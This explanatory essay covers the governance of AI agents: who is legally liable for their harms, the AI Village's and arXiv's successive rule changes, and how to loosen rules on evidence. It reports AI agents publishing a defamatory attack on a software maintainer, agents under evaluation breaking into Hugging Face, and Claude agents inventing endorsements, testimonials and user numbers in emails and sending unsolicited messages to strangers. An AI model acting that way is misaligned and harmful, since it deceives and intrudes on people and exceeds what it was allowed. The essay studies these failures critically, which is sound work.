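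A recipient also needs a way to tell whether a named operator is genuine. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to operate MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Matching keys would prove that the claimant controls the account, but not who they are. The nitrate group could do better by listing its agent's address on the university's website, where the hydrologist can check it.

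### Who is responsible in law

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law doesn't treat it as a legal person. A claim has to be against someone who built the agent, ran it or provided the platform where it acted.

The operator is the most obvious candidate. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling settled a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but it applied the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells customers, whatever tool it uses.

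California has since put a similar idea into statute. AB 316, which according to Srinivasan (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The instruction file and the message "you respond, dont ask me" would make that argument harder for an operator like MJ Rathbun's.

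Even if the operator had been named, Shambaugh might have had no legal claim against them. In his February posts he called the attack defamatory, but in March he told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous, because the false parts weren't seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He could have used someone to take the post down and stop the agent within hours. He also thought that courts, which can take years, would be too slow if such attacks became common.

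The liability of model developers is less settled. AB 316 also prevents them from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously, but a court would still have to decide whether a developer was at fault when a stranger configured the agent badly. A developer can cut off a customer who uses its model through its own servers, but not somebody who has downloaded an open model. Shambaugh stresses that no central company could have shut down agents like MJ Rathbun.

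Sometimes the developer is also the operator. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation that followed on OpenAI's premises. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The courts have yet to decide what OpenAI owes, but it is clear which company to sue. AI Frontiers warns that later attacks may be harder to trace, and that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse.

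Platforms have the most useful records and, in the United States, the strongest legal protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally shields them from liability for what their users post, so GitHub, which hosted MJ Rathbun's blog, would probably not be liable for it. It is unsettled whether the law also protects a company whose own model wrote the text.

GitHub makes a human responsible for every automated account, but the recipient of an agent's action may be unable to find out who that human is. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding MJ Rathbun's operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to Google for the identity of whoever holds that address, and perhaps more after that. He wants laws that require agents to identify themselves, hold operators liable, make agents traceable to their operators, and oblige platforms to enforce these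 rules.

An act is harder to trace to a responsible person when several agents take part. Srinivasan argues that current proposals assume one developer, one company that deploys the system and one user, while companies already connect agents from different providers. The Village's agents faced this problem on a small scale when an outside agent helped them submit a comment to a US government body. If that comment had contained a false statement, the operators of the Village's agents and of the outside agent could have blamed each other. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records of which agent did what.

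A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would build part of such a system. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the standards agency NIST would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, its registration and what its user has authorised it to do. Agents certified by a recognised body would count as complying with the act unless someone showed otherwise. The firm lists liability for an agent's unauthorised or mistaken actions among the bill's open questions. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the bill would also set up a list of agent software providers to help people establish human ownership. But MJ Rathbun ran on freely downloadable software, and Shambaugh couldn't have learned from a list of providers alone whose computer it was on.

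## How the rules change after failures

Operators and publishers usually rewrite their rules for AI after something has gone wrong. The AI Village and arXiv have both done so several times since autumn 2025, and both left records that show when the rules changed. The Village's organisers run the agents and can change the agents' instructions overnight. arXiv only receives papers, so it has to influence agents through the people who submit the agents' work.

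### The Village's emails

On 20 October 2025 the organisers told the Village's agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could, according to AI Digest, and the agents began emailing charities about their benefits tool. On 3 November the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle game, and the agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. The model-written summary of that goal on AI Digest lists the number of emails as more than 120.

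Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines about 300 emails that four Claude agents tried to send in two weeks. Most contained errors. Many of the charity emails repeated the false endorsement from Heifer International. The puzzle game campaign had no such error to repeat, but most of the agents still began inventing things after five to ten emails, having started out accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" were using the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up teacher testimonials and player numbers.

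This drift makes it risky to check only the first few messages, because the agents' first five were their most truthful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were all accurate, but seven may be too few to show whether it would have drifted too.

The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Tekofsky's post now says that the agents "attempted to send" the emails. The original version, which Willison quoted in December, said that they "sent" them, and added that the invented addresses "luckily" offered some protection. Strangers were protected that autumn mostly because the agents were bad at finding addresses. The organisers published the post on 21 November and left the rules on email as they were.

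The protection was gone a month later, when on 22 December the organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to AI Digest, an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, and the organisers advised the agents to pursue many ideas in parallel. The easiest way for an agent with an email account to meet these terms was to write to a lot of people.

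On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to three famous programmers within half an hour. It emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Rob Pike at 10:43. According to the logs that Willison recovered, it emailed Pike about six minutes after finding his real address. The agent had a procedure for checking that each email had gone out, and recorded that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59, but it had no procedure for asking whether Pike would want the email. GPT-5.2 thanked a charity that teaches research computing and told it "no reply needed", which reduced the chance of getting the confirmation that the goal required.

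Pike posted the email on Bluesky and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." The organisers changed the agents' prompt almost at once, probably on 26 December, to forbid unsolicited email, and sent the agents a message with the same instruction. Binksmith said the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers had not worked out how to handle it. That is hard to reconcile with the agents' 300 emails in the autumn, even if most of them never arrived. Binksmith also said the organisers should probably have added the rule about two months earlier, when the agents started writing to charities.

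### From an email rule to an approval rule

The December rule covered only email, but the agents had other ways to reach people. In March 2026 they opened more than 20 issues on strangers' GitHub projects. In April an account named Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) posted updates on the Village's charity fundraiser to an open thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the same model also tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two discussion sites for humans, but its writing did not look human.

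The organisers' later rule, which requires approval for each contact, is better because it covers the effect on people rather than one way of reaching them. The organisers' FAQ doesn't say when the rule began, but it was in force by summer 2026, since it appears in the FAQ that Binksmith first published on 16 June and in the AI Village blog's copy from July. The message that set the March goal doesn't mention approval, but that goal was about contacting other agents, which the rule exempts, so the omission is only weak evidence that the rule didn't exist yet. Researchers with access to the Village's dated log of prompt changes could probably find the exact day.

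The evidence that either rule worked is thin. Binksmith reported that the agents were "taking it on board and switching their approach completely", but this was on the first day of the email rule. In the 2026 fundraiser, the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a 37-writer blogging platform for agents. This could be indirect evidence that the email rule had pushed their outreach away from people, but Tekofsky attributes it to the previous goal, for which the agents had just spent a week talking to outside agents.

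The agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 in 2025. Tekofsky mainly blames a loss of human interest. People could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The rule against emailing people may therefore not explain most of the drop. Measuring the rule's effect would require counting emails to strangers per hour of running time before and after 26 December, preferably under similar goals. The Village's published data should make this possible.

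### arXiv's four changes in a year

arXiv hosts preprints, papers that authors share before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions for basic standards and relevance but don't referee them. The first change came on 31 October 2025 and applied to computer science. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that authors of review articles and position papers must get them through peer review at a journal or conference before submitting them. arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper, but moderators had let them in at their discretion, according to The Decoder. Low-effort articles written by language models had made that discretion expensive.

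The second change, on 21 January 2026, required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, a university email address had been enough. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

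In March 2026 arXiv's monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time. On 14 May Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban applies to every listed author, according to the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day.

The standard of proof is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model had generated. Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media quotes, include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers from the experiments. Dietterich reasons that if the authors missed something that obvious, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

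According to the news summary site Particle News, a moderator documents the problem, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal. Under Dietterich's announcement, anyone returning from a ban would have to get each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year and only some will need peer review before posting, typically for three papers.

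Sigurðsson also said that arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they agreed to be on the paper, because a fabricated paper may carry the names of people who have never heard of it. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, he said, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration and may suspend only that member.

The fourth change, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new papers per calendar month, in every field. Rejected papers count towards this limit. A 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time still applies, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. arXiv already limited some prolific submitters, but Gault (2026) reports that it had left this to individual moderators.

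| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| March 2026 | More than 30,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

The October figure, a record at the time, comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). Submissions rose 4.4% from September, more than the average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. Authors can't have rushed papers into September to beat the cap, because arXiv announced it on the day it began. Still, one month is very little evidence, and October's total might have been higher without the cap.

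Total submissions are also a poor measure of whether the cap worked. arXiv wanted to stop a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time. It could succeed even if total submissions kept rising, as long as the increase came from more people each submitting one or two decent papers. Better measures would be how long an ordinary paper waits, how many papers moderators reject, and how many support tickets staff receive. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 tickets, more than one for every five papers.

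### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

Research integrity specialists mostly welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it widely. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes Reese Richardson of Northwestern University, who cited a study by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, and others. The study found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025 and estimated that thousands of papers with such references will appear on arXiv every year.

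Each ban and each appeal takes staff time. If arXiv found 3,000 such papers in a year and spent two hours on each, it would need about three people working full time, not counting appeals. Richardson also saw a problem with enforcing the rule selectively, which would save time but give authors who think they will probably escape punishment little reason to check their references.

Even a small risk of a one-year ban from arXiv could persuade an ordinary researcher to check that references exist. The ban is a severe penalty in fields where everyone reads arXiv, and checking a reference takes a minute or two. A paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) probably has less to fear, since it can replace one banned customer with another. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills, argued that research has plenty of rules and few ways to enforce them.

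More fundamentally, the ban punishes only carelessness that leaves visible traces. An author can use a program to confirm that every reference exists and delete the model's leftover remarks, and still submit a paper that no person has read. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer unread papers will contain the proof needed for a ban. Requiring less proof would catch more of them, but would also expose honest authors to a year's ban on a moderator's suspicion. Sigurðsson expects detection tools to become outdated quickly too, because models improve and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does.

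The reasons arXiv gave for the October cap fit this account. It complained of thin papers on narrow subjects, "salami papers" that split one study into several, and dense papers written by AI, all of which can have perfect references.

### Whether the cap is fair

Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many independent papers one person could write, and moderators dealt with the few people who far exceeded it. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out good practice for authors with AI tools and improves its moderation. Dietterich argues that it is unfair for a relatively small group of authors to submit many poor papers when this can make everyone else wait days or weeks longer.

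Avasthi replies that if a small group causes the trouble, arXiv should act against that group. Submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories roughly doubled, yet the cap applies equally to all. Avasthi says it will hurt, among others, a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline.

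The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, which weakens the laboratory example, because a lab with two eligible members can post all three papers in the same month. An astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit this way, and arXiv's guidance advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. The student may have a real problem, although the cap delays a third chapter by a few weeks at most. The cap most restricts someone who works alone with agents and produces a lot of good research, because they have no co-authors to share the submissions with.

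Avasthi points out that paper mills can rotate submitters too. The endorsement rule makes this harder, because a mill posting 40 papers a month now needs 20 submitters with a record in the field or an endorsement. arXiv could also look for groups of accounts that endorse one another. So the two rules probably work better together than alone, though a mill whose customers are already established authors would avoid both.

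Avasthi has a stronger case about rejected papers. arXiv's reasoning supports counting them toward the monthly allowance, since moderators spend time on them too. But when a moderator wrongly rejects a paper, the author also loses half of that month's allowance. Authors may therefore hold back early or unusual work, which preprint servers exist to share. arXiv could return the allowance when an author wins an appeal.

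Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to handle the growth. Papers that link their claims to data, code and a record of how the work was done would move quickly, while papers that readers must take entirely on trust would wait. Machines would check whether the statistics match the data. An advantage is that this rewards something other than low output, and researchers who use agents properly can produce such records easily. Avasthi thinks the records would be hard to fake on a large scale. That seems optimistic, because an agent that can write a paper can also generate plausible data and the code to analyse it. The proposal would still catch a lot of lazy work, but arXiv would first need time to build and test the system, and it says the cap is meant to give it that time.

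### What set off each change

| Change | What prompted it | What it did | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village, December 2025 | A public complaint | Told agents not to send unsolicited email | Forums and code sites |
| Village, by summer 2026 | Agents' poor judgment of what people wanted | Put a person in charge of each contact | Replies and outside AIs |
| arXiv, October 2025 | Low-effort reviews | Enforced an old limit and moved the checking to journals | Research papers, and other fields |
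| arXiv, January 2026 | Fraudulent submissions | Made newcomers find an endorser | Authors with a record |
| arXiv, May 2026 | Unchecked AI text | Attached a penalty to an existing duty | Unread papers without obvious traces |
| arXiv, October 2026 | The number of submissions | Replaced moderators' discretion with a fixed cap | Groups that rotate submitters |

The Village's email rule illustrates why complaints are a poor trigger for changing rules. In the autumn, charity workers and journalists received emails that were mostly false, and the organisers changed nothing. The note to Pike was flattering, and nobody has reported serious errors in it. This less harmful message led to the rule because Pike is famous and was very angry. An organisation that waits for complaints will protect people with large audiences first.

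A count applies equally to everyone, but someone has to act on it. The Village's organisers had a count of about 300 in November. They used it to ask whether models lie, a good research question, but didn't treat it as a reason to stop the emails. arXiv's moderators had counts for years but imposed the general cap only when submissions had doubled in two years. Neither organisation seems to have decided in advance what number would make it act.

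None of the six changes came from a prediction, although at least one of the failures was predictable. Once Tekofsky had reported that invented addresses were protecting strangers, people could reasonably have guessed that a better model would find real ones. Of the two organisations, arXiv came closer to acting on a prediction. In October 2025 it said that it might extend its rule on reviews and position papers to other fields if they saw similar waves of AI-written submissions. This told authors what to expect and committed arXiv to watching those fields.

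The changes also differ in who does the extra work. Tightening a rule by instruction, as the Village did in December, takes almost no effort, but it relies on the agents to obey. Moving a rule from instruction or discretion to enforcement takes more effort at first. The work afterwards depends on what the organisation has to establish. Software can check arXiv's cap of two with almost no judgment, but somebody has to examine evidence for each ban.

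Shifting the burden onto the sender makes flooding more work for whoever causes it. The Village's organisers now have to read their agents' proposed messages before strangers do, which is fair because they chose to run the experiment. matplotlib's rule that a person must understand any code they submit had the same aim. arXiv's changes fit this pattern less well, since they moved much of the work to third parties. Journal referees, who are mostly unpaid, now vet the review articles that arXiv's volunteers used to see, and established authors have to decide whether a stranger deserves an endorsement. An honest newcomer without contacts in the field may struggle to get one.

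Whether a rule change dealt with the cause of a failure depends on what one thinks the cause was. In the Village, the goals were part of the cause, because the organisers had asked agents to win people's appreciation without giving them a reason to consider the burden each message placed on its recipient. The approval rule gives them that reason, which the email rule did not. At arXiv, AI has made papers easy to write, while researchers still advance their careers by having many of them. arXiv can't change how universities hire, so it can only make submitting harder or reviewing easier.

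### Loosening a rule on evidence

Organisations seldom loosen these rules as carefully as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Before making automatic checks the default, it measured how often human approval and the automatic check caught a dangerous command. The Village's organisers also reduced human involvement when they closed the chat to viewers in August 2025, because newer models no longer needed so much help, but they based this on watching the agents rather than on a test. Sigurðsson describes a reinstatement procedure at arXiv that loosens the rule for one author at a time, based on three peer-reviewed papers.

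Rules are rarely loosened, partly because the harm done by an overly strict rule often goes unnoticed. A stranger who never receives a useful email doesn't know to complain. Authors do complain about arXiv's cap, but Avasthi notes that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting it, only a promise to monitor and adjust. A temporary rule with no end date or numerical threshold for removal can easily become permanent because nobody is responsible for removing it.

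Apache Magpie's rules avoid this by stating the condition in advance, with their minimum of two release cycles of confirmation by hand. The nitrate group could do something similar for its appointment reminders:

> Until 1 June, a researcher reads every reminder before the agent sends it and logs any correction. If the last 150 needed no correction, the agent may then send reminders by itself, and a researcher reads ten a month. Any complaint or serious error brings back full review.

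If none of 150 reminders needs correcting, the true error rate is probably below 2%. That may be good enough for reminders, where a mistake means somebody waits at home on the wrong day, but not for advice about drinking water. The monthly sample of ten is only a rough safeguard, because at a 2% error rate it would contain no errors in about four months out of five. It would quickly reveal a sudden change, though, such as an agent that starts getting every date wrong.

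To learn from failures, the group needs an incident log. Alzahrani's workspace notes and the Village's log of prompt changes show that operators do keep dated records. A useful entry would also state which rule applied at the time, whether the agent still had it in context, how many people the action reached, and which figure should fall if the fix works. If the Village's organisers had written such an entry in November, it would have recorded that a few dozen misleading emails were delivered and that no rule prohibited sending them.

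The count of 150 should start again whenever the group changes the agent's model, tools or instructions. The earlier record of good behaviour describes the old set-up, and a more capable model may be able to do harm that the old one couldn't. The Village's agents mostly failed to reach charities and journalists in the autumn, but in December a newer model found Rob Pike's address within minutes.
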